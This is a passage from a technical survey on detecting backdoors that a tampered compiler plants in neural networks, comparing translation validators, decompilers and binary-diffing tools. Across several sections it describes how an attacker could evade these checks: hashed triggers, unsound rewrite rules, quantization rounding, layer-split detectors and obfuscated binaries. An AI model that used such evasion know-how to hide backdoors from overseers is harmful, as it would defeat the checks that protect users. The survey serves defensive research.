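The malicious code made up about 1–1.5% of each file. A line-by-line comparison could have narrowed the search to roughly that share of the code, but participants would still have had to decide whether the extra lines were an attack or a useful feature. If they had known which file was the original, they could have asked for an explanation of every addition.

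### Undetectable backdoors in the weights

Some backdoors are provably undetectable in a model's weights, but the proofs concern a defender who has no clean copy, so they don't rule out detection by comparison. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider a dishonest trainer who gives the defender a finished model. The defender can read every weight and must decide whether the trainer planted a backdoor.

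The theorem applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix A, which reduces n numbers to a smaller number, m. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. An honest trainer draws the entries of A at random from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer first chooses a secret list z, in which each of the n entries is 1 or −1, then draws A in such a way that Az is very close to zero. As a result,

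A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and adding z to an input hardly changes the model's output. The attacker can use this to make pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can find comparably close pairs in a reasonable time. This is a different kind of control from ImpNet's, since z does not make the model give a label of the attacker's choice.

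Bogdanov and colleagues prove that matrices made this way have almost the same distribution as honest ones. Even with unlimited computing power, a test given only the finished model has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million numbers (n) to 100 (m), this is about 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier constructed backdoors that were hard to detect even when the weights were visible, but only for networks with one hidden layer and against tests with limited computing power.

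The proof compares two ways of drawing a random matrix, not a matrix before and after tampering. The trainer plants the backdoor while creating the model, so there is no earlier, clean version. A graph diff would not help, because both sides would contain the same matrix. A malicious compiler using this method would have to replace the first layer of an existing model, and a defender who compared the constants with the reference would find that the matrix had changed.

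## How can a check tell tampering from an ordinary optimization?

A graph diff reports operations that have no match, but someone still has to decide whether each one belongs to an attack or a harmless optimization. Translation validation avoids most of these decisions by checking, for one particular compilation, that the compiled model computes the same function as the original. The check can pass even if the compiler merges, splits or reorders operations, as long as the results are the same for every input. A hidden subgraph changes the result when its trigger is present, so no correct proof of equality can exist.

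The defender has to repeat translation validation for every compiled model, because it proves nothing about the compiler in general. The developers of a formally verified compiler prove in advance that it will always translate correctly. Translation validation has the advantage of not needing such a proof, so it can work with a compiler that is proprietary, changes every week or is malicious.

The goal is semantic equivalence, the strictest of Chen and colleagues' three standards. Real compilers do not meet it because of rounding, so most validators replace the computer's arithmetic with exact real numbers or something more abstract.

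### Searching for a counterexample

One kind of validator turns both graphs into formulas and searches for an input on which they differ. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The check has four steps:

1. Give both graphs the same unknown input, x.
2. Write an equation for each operation, until each graph's output is a formula in x.
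3. Add the condition that the two outputs differ.
4. Run the solver. If it proves that no x meets all the conditions, the graphs are equal. If some x does, the solver returns it as a counterexample.

In the running example, the source model becomes

f = ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/r, where r ≥ 0 and r² = 1

The conditions on r encode √1.0 and force r to be 1, so f = 0.1x + 0.2, which is also the honest build's formula. The condition that the two formulas differ therefore reduces to 0 ≠ 0, which no x can satisfy, so the solver has proved the formulas equal.

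The tampered build is g = (1 − t)(0.1x + 0.2) + 9t, where t is 1 if x = 7 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the source gives

g − f = t(8.8 − 0.1x)

This can differ from zero only if t is 1, which requires x = 7, so the solver returns 7. It derives this value from the condition in the formula rather than by trying numbers one by one, so a trigger of 7,351,204 would be just as easy to find.

### Solvers on real compilers and models

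mlir-tv, a validator from 2022, applies this method to MLIR. It takes a function from before and after a compiler pass, with no hints from the compiler about what the pass did. The main difficulty is floating-point arithmetic, because a formula that describes every bit of every addition is very expensive to solve.

mlir-tv therefore replaces addition with an unknown function that has only a few stated properties, such as x + y = y + x. If two programs agree whatever that function is, they also agree for the computer's addition. The numbers can be very short codes, since the solver only has to tell them apart. To check that a + b may become b + a, it needs at most four different numbers, so two bits each are enough. In the developers' tests, this was 13.6 times faster on average than exact floating-point arithmetic.

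A check that uses this abstraction never misses a real difference, but it can reject a correct optimization. When a check fails, mlir-tv tries again with a more detailed abstraction. Constant folding is still a problem, because 0.3 − 0.1 can't be computed with an unknown function. The user can switch to exact floating-point arithmetic, but the honest build of the running example would then fail, because its last digits differ from the source's at x = 2. The proof above succeeds only because it uses real numbers.

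The developers ran mlir-tv on MLIR's own unit tests, which contain 2,467 pairs of functions. It validated 433 tests, timed out on eight and failed on eight. The others presumably used features it did not support. The developers also split three small neural networks into functions of about ten instructions and checked seven compiler passes. All seven checks succeeded for a text classifier, but for two image models the checks on the last two passes failed because of unsupported operations.

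*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used a solver on much larger models. It compares a model written for one device with the plan that spreads its training over thousands of chips. The plan is not a compiled artifact, but the problem is similar because it heavily rewrites the graph and must still compute the same function.

TrainVerify makes the problem manageable in two ways. First, it cuts both graphs into short stages at tensors known to correspond, proves each pair of stages equal, and joins the proofs. Second, it shrinks the tensors. Every element of a matrix product comes from the same formula, so a proof for tiny matrices can extend to very large ones. Lu and colleagues prove that this is valid under certain conditions. For example, the shrunken matrices must leave at least two terms in each sum so that there is still an addition to check.

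With these techniques, TrainVerify took eight hours to check a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 graphics chips, using a server with 32 cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Checking a plan for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, took nine hours. The tool also caught all 14 known bugs that the researchers reproduced in a smaller model.

Shrinking tensors could be risky when the compiler is an adversary. The proof assumes that an operation treats all elements of a tensor alike, but a trigger detector may examine only certain pixels. Before relying on the smaller version, a defender would have to confirm that every operation in the artifact, including any the attacker added, satisfies this assumption.

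### Rewriting until the outputs meet

Equality saturation can prove two graphs equal without searching for a counterexample. It starts from a list of rewrite rules, equations such as a/1 = a that hold for all values. An ordinary optimizer applies a rule by replacing one expression with another, but equality saturation keeps both. In an example from *eqsat* (Merckx, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a rule equates x × 2 with a shift of x's bits by one place, and both expressions go in an e-class, a group of expressions known to be equal. The e-classes together form an e-graph.

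If a and b are in the same e-class, then f(a) and f(b) must be equal for any operation f. This property, called congruence, carries equalities through the graph from the inputs towards the outputs.

To compare two graphs, a validator puts both into one e-graph and applies the rules until they add nothing new or the tool reaches a limit. The graphs are equivalent if their outputs end up in the same e-class. The honest build of the running example gets there in six steps:

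| Step | Reason | Expressions that join the same e-class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | same input and constant | 0.1x in the source and 0.1x in the build |
| 2 | constant folding | √1.0 and 1 |
| 3 | a/1 = a | the source's output and (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 |
| 4 | (a + b) − c = a + (b − c) | (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 and 0.1x + (0.3 − 0.1) |
| 5 | constant folding | 0.3 − 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 6 | congruence | 0.1x + (0.3 − 0.1) and 0.1x + 0.2, the build's output |

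With the tampered build, the same steps show that the source's output equals 0.1x + 0.2, which is now an intermediate value in the graph. The tampered build's own output, the final addition, stays in a separate e-class. No sequence of correct rules could merge the two e-classes, because their values differ at x = 7. The validator reports the attacker's six operations as unmerged nodes without testing x = 7 or analyzing the comparison's purpose.

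### Why a longer trigger does not help the attacker

The 300-bit image trigger that Clifford and colleagues built has far too many possible masks for a defender to search. A proof of equality covers every input, so the defender doesn't need to search them. A trigger detector that compares 300 values also leaves at least as much unexplained material in the graph as one that compares a single value.

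A solver could probably recover the mask of a simple detector, because the graph contains it as a constant. An attacker could prevent this by making the detector compare a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored value. The solver would then have to reverse the hash to find a counterexample, so it would run out of time and return "unknown". Equality saturation would still report the hash operations as unmerged.

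The defender is therefore safe only if they treat "unknown" as a failure. A patient attacker can easily get past a validator that accepts any artifact for which it finds no counterexample.

### Checking a 405-billion-parameter model

Equality saturation stores every version of every expression, so the e-graph can grow very quickly. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, found that it ran out of resources on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested, if they gave it the whole graph at once. Their tool, Scalify, compares a single-device version of a model with the version that a compiler produces for many chips. It works as follows:

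1. *Partition the graphs.* Scalify cuts both graphs at the boundaries between layers, then cuts each layer into stages that depend only on earlier results. It can process different parts of a stage in parallel.
2. *Reuse earlier results.* Large models repeat nearly identical layers many times. Scalify makes a fingerprint of each pair of layers, one from each graph, and copies the earlier result if it has already checked an identical pair. The researchers call this layer memoization.
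3. *Track where the data went.* Scalify records facts such as "this tensor is one slice of that one". It also works out whether two different sequences of reshapes and transposes put the same numbers in the same places.
4. *Compare the outputs.* If the outputs of a layer match, Scalify moves on to the next. If not, it looks for operations that it could not verify although it had verified their inputs, and reports the lines of source code that produced them.

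Tracking the data matters because two tensors can have the same shape but hold their numbers in a different order. A bug in one of Amazon's frameworks gave a tensor the right shape but confused two of its dimensions, so the model produced wrong answers without any error message.

In the tampered running example, the last step would flag the comparison of x with 7, because its only varying input, x, matches the source but the comparison does not. An analyst would therefore start at this comparison, which detects the trigger, rather than at the final addition, where the outputs diverge.

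Zulkifli and colleagues ran Scalify on an ordinary computer with six cores and 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Layers | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 1 minute 52 seconds |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56 | 3 minutes 1 second |

The time grows with the number of layers but not with the size of the tensors, because a matrix multiplication is one node however large the matrices are. The Mixtral models take longer for their size because their graphs have more nodes and need a finer analysis.

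The researchers cite a preprint when they write that TrainVerify takes days on the 405B model, but the published version gives eight hours. Scalify is still far faster, but TrainVerify checked a complete training step on thousands of chips, while Scalify checked graphs for running a finished model on 32 cores. A defender looking for a hidden subgraph in a deployed model needs only the second kind of check.

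In a test, Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs re-created from several machine-learning systems, each in under a minute. It identified the faulty instruction in ten cases and the faulty function or data structure in the other seven. The two bugs it missed arose outside graph compilation.

Scalify also found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks, all of which made models compute incorrect results. In one, the PyTorch function was correct, but the compiler introduced an inconsistency in numerical precision. Of all the bugs, this one is most like a hidden subgraph, because someone who read only the source would not have found it.

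### Loops and hardware commands

A graph validator treats a matrix multiplication as one node. Other tools check what happens after lowering, when the compiler turns that node into loops or commands for a chip.

*HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies equality saturation to MLIR code that contains loops. In one example, a loop computes "not (a and b)" for each of 101 pairs of bits. An optimizer can change this to "(not a) or (not b)", which a fixed rule covers. The optimizer can also split the loop into blocks of three. The rule for that depends on the block size, so HEC has to generate it from the programs while it runs.

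HEC processed more than 100,000 lines of code in 40 minutes. It revealed two kinds of error in MLIR's optimizer. When the optimizer unrolled some loops, the new code could run when it shouldn't. When it merged other loops, it changed the order in which they read and wrote memory. The tests used PolyBenchC, a set of short numerical programs, not complete neural networks.

For some chips, a compiler replaces an entire linear layer with a few commands, and the hardware performs the arithmetic. The compiled program doesn't describe what those commands do. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bolt, a tool that supplies this description using a formal description of the chip. Bolt expands the commands into the loops that the hardware carries out. A user rewrites the compiler's code so that its loops line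 up with these, and specifies how the chip arranges the tensors in its memory. A solver then proves that the two sets of loops give the same output.

Bolt needs no information about how the compiler chose the commands, so an independent checker could use it. Gaonkar and colleagues verified several such translations for two open-source accelerators. The hardest was a linear layer, whose combined program had 29 loops, some nested seven deep. Bolt is a prototype that requires a lot of skilled work, and its proofs apply to particular tensor sizes. A defender would also need a formal description of their chip and would have to trust that the real chip matches it.

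*Automated Translation Validation of a Compiler* (Melchert, 2025) describes a more automatic method that also extends to the hardware design. The method checks each major stage of the compiler in turn, but relies on scheduling information from the compiler.

### When an honest build fails

A validator based on rewrite rules can prove only what its rules allow. Without the rule a/1 = a, the honest build of the running example would fail validation just as the tampered one does. Zulkifli and colleagues describe Scalify as sound but not complete: any graph it verifies is correct, but it may fail to verify some correct graphs. After a failure, the defender would have to examine the leftover nodes, as with an ordinary diff, to tell whether the graph had been tampered with or the validator lacked a rule.

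Writing the rules takes work. Scalify's 25 general rules and its support for the graph's operators take up about 6,500 lines of code. Adding another way of splitting a model across chips took only two new rules and 30 lines. But compilers change constantly, and each new optimization could cause false alarms until someone adds a rule for it.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool meant to remove this work by learning rules as it runs. Emerge runs two versions of a model on sample inputs and looks for places where their values match within a small tolerance. It then proposes a rule to explain each match. If the rule involves only simple operations, a solver tries to prove it. Otherwise, Emerge tests it on random inputs.

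Emerge took between 11 seconds and six minutes to verify each of five models. It used 86 rules across the five. A solver had proved 64 of them, and random tests supported the other 22. Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems.

This compromise is sensible for ordinary debugging, but it could let a hidden subgraph through. The subgraph leaves normal outputs unchanged, so the tampered model's values would match the source's on the sample inputs, and Emerge could propose a rule that equates the two. In the running example, the solver would reject this rule because it fails at x = 7. In a real model, the rule might contain an operation that Emerge can test only with random inputs, which would almost certainly not include a 300-bit trigger. Emerge could then accept the backdoor as a legitimate optimization.

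Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the tested rules may be wrong and could cause the tool to wrongly judge two graphs equivalent. They also note that the tool does not explore branches that the sample inputs never activate, so it missed two of the known bugs. A defender could use Emerge's learned rules more safely by accepting only those that a solver has proved.

### When a proof is wrong or proves too little

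Even a simplification rule that looks obvious can be wrong in floating-point arithmetic. MLIR used to replace x + 0.0 with x, which is correct for real numbers. But floating-point numbers include a separate negative zero, and −0.0 + 0.0 gives 0.0, not −0.0. MLIR's developers corrected the rule after mlir-tv revealed the error.

An attacker who knows the validator's rules could look for one that fails on a particular input. Suppose a validator contains the rule a/a = 1, which is false when a is 0. The attacker replaces the comparison in the running example with

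t = 1 − (x − 7)/(x − 7)

The validator simplifies the fraction to 1, derives that t is always 0, and accepts the tampered build as equal to the source. But when x is 7, the compiled model calculates 0/0 and outputs "not a number". A single false rule is enough to cause this error, because congruence spreads its consequences through the rest of the graph.

Proofs over real numbers also ignore rounding. A validator that relied on them would accept the crafted models of Chen and colleagues, whose backdoor depends on rounding differences between the original and compiled versions. A validator that accounted for rounding would detect a difference, but it would also reject most legitimate builds.

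A proof also cannot cover code that the validator does not model. TrainVerify and Scalify use a standard definition for each operation and do not inspect the kernel that implements it. If a kernel labelled as a matrix multiplication also contains a trigger detector, both tools will treat it as an ordinary multiplication. Bolt and HEC could narrow this gap, but neither has verified all the kernels of a complete model.

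The validator may also depend on the compiler it checks. Scalify gets both graphs from the framework's own tools, and a modified compiler records how their input tensors correspond. Scalify assumes these records are correct. A malicious compiler could change a weight and record the new tensor as a copy of the original. Emerge is safer in this respect because it compares the weights' values.

A validator can sometimes use information from the compiler safely. *Translation Validation of Tensor Programming Languages* (Clément, 2022) uses annotations from the compiler for Halide, a language for processing images and arrays, to link each step of the generated code to the original definition. If a validator treats such links only as suggestions and proves each one independently, a false link makes the proof fail, but accepting a link without proof creates a security problem.

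### Tests on bugs, not backdoors

Nobody seems to have tested any of these tools on a deliberately hidden subgraph with a trigger. In the closest tests, Lu et al. and Zulkifli et al. put errors into models on purpose. These errors imitated accidental mistakes, such as a missing sum across chips or a tensor split in the wrong place. They were not designed to escape a validator, and many would also affect ordinary inputs.

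A validator with correct rules and a trustworthy reference should refuse to verify either a backdoor or a bug, whatever the programmer intended, because both make the two functions unequal. It would probably catch the graph-level version of ImpNet, because the operations ImpNet adds are ordinary comparisons and arithmetic.

A useful direct test would be to compile the same models with a clean and a tampered copy of TVM, then compare both results with a trusted export. Scalify and TrainVerify would first need adapting, since neither was built for TVM. The clean builds might be more informative than the tampered ones, because a validator that rejects many clean builds would leave its users with the same manual work as a graph diff.

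## When does a graph comparison miss the tampering?

Graph diffs and equivalence proofs both start from two graphs. They detect tampering only if the defender can get a graph of the program that will run, the attacker has not altered the graphs, and the tampering affects something that the tool compares. The first condition often fails because many compiled models are plain machine code.

### What a tampered binary looks like

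Clifford and colleagues looked for their own backdoor in a BERT model that their tampered copy of TVM had compiled for an x86 processor. They used Ghidra, a reverse-engineering program that translates machine code into something closer to source code.

The program's top-level control flow (the possible orders in which its parts can run) was unchanged. One function further down called three extra functions that tested for the trigger, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The whole model came to tens of thousands of lines, so the backdoor was only 1 or 2% of it.

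TVM had named these functions after the operations inside them, but someone who publishes a precompiled model could remove the names. In the same binary, Ghidra could not find a name for 114 functions and gave them labels such as FUN_001484c0, so three more unnamed functions would not stand out.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding such a backdoor in a compiled model is intractable in general, but possible for someone who knows exactly which attack to look for. This seems right if the defender has only the binary. If the defender also has a clean build of the same model for comparison, three unexplained function calls would be much easier to find.

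### Recovering a graph from machine code

A decompiler for neural networks tries to turn a binary back into a graph of operators. Researchers have built several, mostly to show that a thief could copy a company's model from its app. A defender could use one to extract the binary's graph for comparison.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, introduced a decompiler called BTD. It works in three stages:

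1. *Identify the operators.* The compiler usually turns each operator, or a few fused ones, into one function. A small neural network reads the function's instructions and predicts which operators it contains.
2. *Connect them.* BTD runs the program and records the memory addresses of each function's inputs and outputs. If one function reads what another has written, BTD draws an edge between them.
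3. *Recover the sizes and weights.* BTD traces how a function calculates one output number and writes the calculation as a formula. In one example, a convolution reads inputs at 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from its starting point. Each number takes four bytes, so these are the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers in memory. They form a 2-by-2 square in an image three numbers wide, which reveals the size of the filter. BTD then copies the weights out of memory.

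Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 x86 programs compiled with TVM, Facebook's Glow and Microsoft's NNFusion. It recovered 59 of the models correctly. For the image models compiled with TVM and Glow, it identified 98–100% of the operators.

Those percentages probably overstate BTD's accuracy on programs unlike its training data. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data, as did 18.3% of its training data for Glow. After they removed the duplicates and retrained BTD, its average accuracy was between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler version and settings.

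Li and colleagues' competing tool, NeuroDeX, uses a large language model to identify operators from decompiled code. It doesn't need separate training for each compiler version, and it works on Arm processors as well as x86. Across 88 ordinary programs, it identified 99.22% of the operators from TVM and 97.62% of those from Glow. It did worse on eight quantized (lower-precision) models, where the recovered versions produced the same label as the original program only 72% of the time.

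Two other decompilers also support several types of processor. DnD (2022) uses symbolic execution, which is so slow that its developers tested it on only three small models. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) monitors the program as it runs. Li and colleagues write that NeuroScope supports only 12 operators and that neither tool handles compiler optimizations well.

### Would a decompiler recover the hidden subgraph?

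Nobody seems to have tested these tools on a tampered model. Liu and colleagues designed BTD for common models from standard compilers, and Li and colleagues also assume common models and standard compilers.

Liu and colleagues' tests of the decompiler BTD would not reveal whether it had missed a backdoor. They checked most of their results by recompiling the recovered model and comparing its outputs with the original program's on 100 photographs. If BTD had left out a trigger detector, the outputs would still have matched on every photograph.

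BTD could leave out an inserted subgraph because it may find no known operator in the subgraph's function. It treats such a function as one the compiler added for a routine job, such as managing memory. NeuroDeX has a similar weakness. Its list of TVM operators includes addition, multiplication and convolution but no test for equality, so it would have to give ImpNet's detector some other label.

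The decompilers also rely on a single input to run all of the program's code. This normally works because neural networks contain very few branches. Even ReLU, which returns the larger of a number and zero, compiles to an instruction that needs no branch. ImpNet's added operations run on every input, so a decompiler would at least observe them. But an attacker who put the malicious code behind a conditional jump could keep most of it out of the recording, because a clean input would never run it.

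Still, BTD's second stage would probably reveal the graph-level version of ImpNet, even if the first stage had mislabelled its operators. ImpNet's detector reads the model's input, and an extra function writes the final output. Both connections would appear in the memory addresses that BTD records.

The defender would then have to separate these connections from the decompiler's own mistakes. If a model has 200 operators and the decompiler correctly identifies 98% of them, four labels will be wrong, more than the number of functions ImpNet added. Compiler optimizations cause further differences. Liu and colleagues could compare BTD's recovered connections directly with the source model only when TVM's optimizations were off.

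BTD does not work on programs for graphics chips either. Liu and colleagues found that the analysis tools it would need were missing. This is a serious gap because large language models usually run on these chips.

### Binaries that resist decompilation

A compiler can also be designed to make its output hard to analyse. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues first tried four general-purpose programs for disguising code. These gave little protection, and an improved version of BTD's method still recovered 98.5% of the operators.

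The researchers then built NeuroShield, a compilation toolchain for neural networks. It fuses operators in more complex ways, changes the order of their arithmetic and inserts fake operators behind conditions. The same attack now recovered only 3.03% of the operators in three image models and 47.18% in three language models. NeuroShield increased running time by 7.8% to 36.1%.

A malicious compiler could use these methods to hide a subgraph, but an honest company might also use them to protect a valuable model. A fake operator that never runs looks much like a malicious one waiting for a trigger, so a customer who recovered some of the graph would find suspicious branches even in an honest product.

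### Comparing two binaries directly

A defender who has a clean build can skip the graph and compare its binary with the suspect one. This is difficult because different compilers, or different settings of the same compiler, divide the same program into different blocks of instructions. In one function of the encryption library OpenSSL, two blocks in the unoptimized build correspond to a single block in the optimized one.

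*BINALIGNER* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) matches groups of blocks, whereas older tools match single blocks. It starts with two blocks that have the same numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, then grows each into a group by adding neighbouring blocks. A neural network decides whether the two groups are similar enough to match. The F1 score measures accuracy by penalizing both wrong and missed matches. When the two binaries were for different processors, or differed in several ways at once, BinAligner's F1 score was on average 65% higher than those of earlier tools.

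BinAligner could help a defender whose clean build comes from a different compiler. But it compares one pair of functions at a time, so the defender must first work out which functions correspond. The defender would also need to explain any function that has no counterpart, such as ImpNet's three.

Malicious code inside an existing function might be harder to find. BinAligner is designed to tolerate extra blocks, because even compilers without malicious changes add padding and empty instructions. A few malicious blocks could therefore also end up in a matching group. Zhu and colleagues exclude packed and encrypted code, and their case studies cover known vulnerabilities and patches, not compiled neural networks.

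### Graphs printed by the suspect compiler

Many compilers can print their intermediate graphs, but a printout from a suspect compiler can't replace decompilation, because it may not match the machine code.

In the running example, a tampered compiler could print 0.1x + 0.2, then add the attacker's six operations and generate machine code for all eight. The printed graph would match the reference. Printing the graph after every pass has the same weakness.

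A graph file that the runtime executes is much better evidence than one used only for debugging. If the attacker leaves the trigger detector out of the executed file, the runtime will not call it, so the attacker would have to hide the detector inside one of the functions that the file lists. A defender who isn't sure whether the runtime uses a file can change an operation in it and see whether the model's answers change.

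### A reference that already contains the backdoor

The reference graph can be wrong too. Suppose a tampered exporter adds the six operations to the running example before an untampered compiler receives it. The exported file then has 11 operations instead of five. The compiler simplifies the original five to two, as usual, and leaves the added six, so the artifact has eight.

If the defender uses the exported file as the reference, their normalizer also reduces it to eight operations, and all eight match. If they export the source model again with a trusted tool, the normalized reference has only two operations, so the attacker's six have no match.

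### Changes made after the comparison

A graph comparison covers only the file the defender checked, so even a correct one would miss a malicious runtime extension like the one Rahaman and colleagues built.

An attacker can also make changes through the tools below the graph compiler. Clifford and colleagues cite a demonstration that a bug in Microsoft's Macro Assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, could be used to introduce a backdoor. They also cite an attack by Qi and colleagues that changes a model's weights at runtime and requires some control over the operating system.

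The chip itself could be malicious. Childress and colleagues warn that a single malicious element in an accelerator's circuit could reactivate a backdoor that defenders had disabled. No software comparison would reveal this, because the graph and the machine code would both be correct.

### Changes that leave the structure alone

A compiler can damage a model without adding operations. If it turned the running example into 0.1x + 0.9, the graph would still have one multiplication and one addition. A diff that compared only operations and connections would show no difference.

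Qi and colleagues' attack builds a whole trigger detector this way. A convolutional layer applies many small filters to its input and stores them together in one weight tensor. The attack overwrites a few filters in a trained network to form a narrow path that recognises the trigger. Childress and colleagues call this a hidden subgraph, but it uses existing layers, so the computation graph would not need any new nodes.

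Clifford and colleagues list an average attack success rate of 96.1% for this method and an accuracy loss of 0.3%. Childress and colleagues report a success rate above 99% on ImageNet and an accuracy loss of less than 2%. The method works well by either account, so a diff has to compare the values of constants as well as their shapes.

Checking the weights is easy if the compiler copies them unchanged, but quantization changes almost all of them. Suppose the original weights lie between −1 and 1 and the compiler rounds each one to one of 256 evenly spaced values. Neighbouring values are 2/255, or about 0.0078, apart. A defender might accept any weight that has moved by less than this.

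That would let a malicious compiler choose whether to round each weight up or down. For a neuron that adds up 1,000 weights, with every input equal to 1, the effect could be large:

- Rounding every weight to the nearest value produces errors in both directions. They mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about 0.07.
- Rounding every weight up adds about 0.0039 per weight on average, so the total is off by about 3.9.

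An attacker could round up only the weights that respond to the trigger. To detect this, the defender can repeat the quantization and check that each weight has exactly the expected value. The defender needs to know the compiler's method and, in some cases, have the same data. For example, Li and colleagues describe a TVM mode that uses sample data to choose how to scale the numbers in each layer.

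The expected values may not be safe either. Clifford and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues on models whose backdoor has no effect at full precision but becomes active after quantization. They give the attack's average success rate as 99.7%. As with the rounding attack by Chen and colleagues, even a perfect comparison would find nothing wrong, because the backdoor is already in the source model.

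A graph comparison can miss a change inside a custom operator, because both graphs may list only the operator's name and settings. The defender has to inspect the operator's code separately.

### Malicious parts that look ordinary

An attacker can split a trigger detector across many layers so that no single part looks suspicious. Childress and colleagues write that graph diffs "frequently fail" against such backdoors, but the source they cite is not evidence about comparing graphs. They cite the same source elsewhere for activation clustering, which looks for poisoned training data in a model's internal values.

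Splitting the detector into parts would help against a reviewer who has no reference graph and must judge whether each part looks normal. It would help much less against a graph comparison, because an added multiplication has no match in the reference graph, however ordinary it looks.

The attacker's best chance of avoiding detection is to use operations that the diff is set to ignore. Quantizing compilers routinely insert operations that rescale numbers and convert them to integers, so a defender might exclude all of these from the diff's output. But these two operations can replace the running example's trigger test. If x is a whole number from 0 to 7, dividing it by 7 and dropping the fraction gives 1 when x is 7 and 0 otherwise. A safe normalizer therefore has to check what each group of operations does before removing it.

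Clifford and colleagues discuss a related attack that could work even if the defender compiles each layer separately. Separate compilation keeps the model's input and final output in different files, so the compiler can't connect them directly. A tampered compiler could instead detect the trigger in the first layer and copy it into an unimportant part of that layer's output, and each later layer would pass it on in the same way. Each file would still contain extra operations, but they would be fewer and would not form a complete path from input to output. The defender would have to compare every layer and then check how the layers fit together.

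### What the benchmarks contain

There is little data for measuring how often these failures happen. In their review of benchmarks, Childress and colleagues found that most cover backdoors in training data or weights:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Hidden operations in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | poisoned data and triggers in the weights | minimal, with none added by a compiler |
| BackdoorBench | poisoned data and altered weights | a few, but no tampering with a compiler's IR |
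| NeurIPS Trojan detection challenge | triggers in the weights | none |
| Sets from individual studies | small collections made for one paper | occasional |

The survey's text contradicts the first row. It describes TrojAI's Round 15, which it dates to 2024, as the first public benchmark to distribute ONNX files with hidden branches. The survey also suggests an addition to "future rounds" of TrojAI, such as Round 14, although Round 14 would have come before Round 15.

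Official records do not support the claim about Round 15. NIST's *Round 9 Holdout Dataset* (2022) identifies a set of language models from January 2022 as Round 9. The programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*) lists every set with its date. Counting forward from Round 9, the fifteenth and sixteenth sets are both from August 2023, one with 360 question-answering models and the other with 814 reinforcement-learning models.

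Round 15 is probably the question-answering set that Majurski (2023) announced on 23 August in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*. Its models answer questions about English text, and some are "poisoned with a known trigger" (NIST, *nlp-question-answering-aug2023-train*, 2023). NIST's description does not mention ONNX files or hidden branches. Other parts of TrojAI may have included architecture backdoors, since the final report has a section on them.

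Even with more of these backdoors, TrojAI would not be a good test of graph comparison. Its 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, represent cases where an outside company builds a model and the customer checks the finished product without a trusted source model to compare it with.

Childress and colleagues recommend new benchmarks with backdoors that appear only during compilation. They also suggest including public models that Protect AI's scanner has flagged. Those models would make poor test cases until someone establishes which of them contain a backdoor, because a detector's results can't be scored without known answers.

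### Which comparison catches which insertion?

A graph comparison misses a compiler's insertion when the defender checks the exported model instead of the compiled graph. This resolves an apparent contradiction in the survey by Childress and colleagues, where a diagram shows a graph diff catching such an insertion but a table lists static checks as "blind" to it. The survey defines static analysis as inspection of the exported model, while the diff in the diagram uses the compiled artifact. Another table supports this reading, since it describes a compiler-inserted branch as visible only in the compiled graph. The diagram is still optimistic, because a defender may not be able to get that graph.

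Clifford and colleagues list 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The table below groups the points that matter most for a graph comparison. It assumes the defender has exported a reference from the source model with trusted tools, and that the normalizer ignores only harmless changes. Each column is a graph to compare with that reference, and each cell gives the chance of finding the change. A model compiled entirely to machine code has no graph file for the runtime, so only the other three columns apply to it.

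| Where the attacker makes the change | Exported file, before compilation | Graph printed by the compiler | Graph file that the runtime executes | Graph recovered from machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or source model | no | no | no | no |
| Exporter | yes | only if the printout is complete | yes | only if the decompiler recovers the extra operations |
| Compiler, by adding operations to the graph | no | only if the printout is complete | yes | only if the decompiler recovers the extra operations |
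| Compiler, by changing weights | no | only if the printout includes the real weights | only if the defender also compares the stored weights | only if the decompiler recovers the weights accurately |
| Code inside a kernel | no | no | no | only if the defender checks what the kernel computes |
| Compiled graph, edited afterwards | no | no | yes | only if the decompiler recovers the extra operations |
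| Runtime extension, operating system or chip | no | no | no | no |

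## Can running both versions reveal the difference?

A defender who can't recover a graph from a compiled model can still run the model. Differential testing means giving the source model and the compiled model the same inputs and comparing their outputs. It works on any binary, and it covers malicious code inside a kernel, which a graph comparison misses. But it checks only the inputs the defender runs. In the running example, only a test at x = 7 would expose the attack.

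### How much difference is normal?

An honest build rarely matches its source exactly, so the defender needs a tolerance. A common test, from the Python library NumPy, accepts a compiled output c and a source output m if

|c − m| ≤ a + r · |m|

The number a is a fixed allowance, and r sets an allowance proportional to the output, because larger numbers have larger rounding errors.

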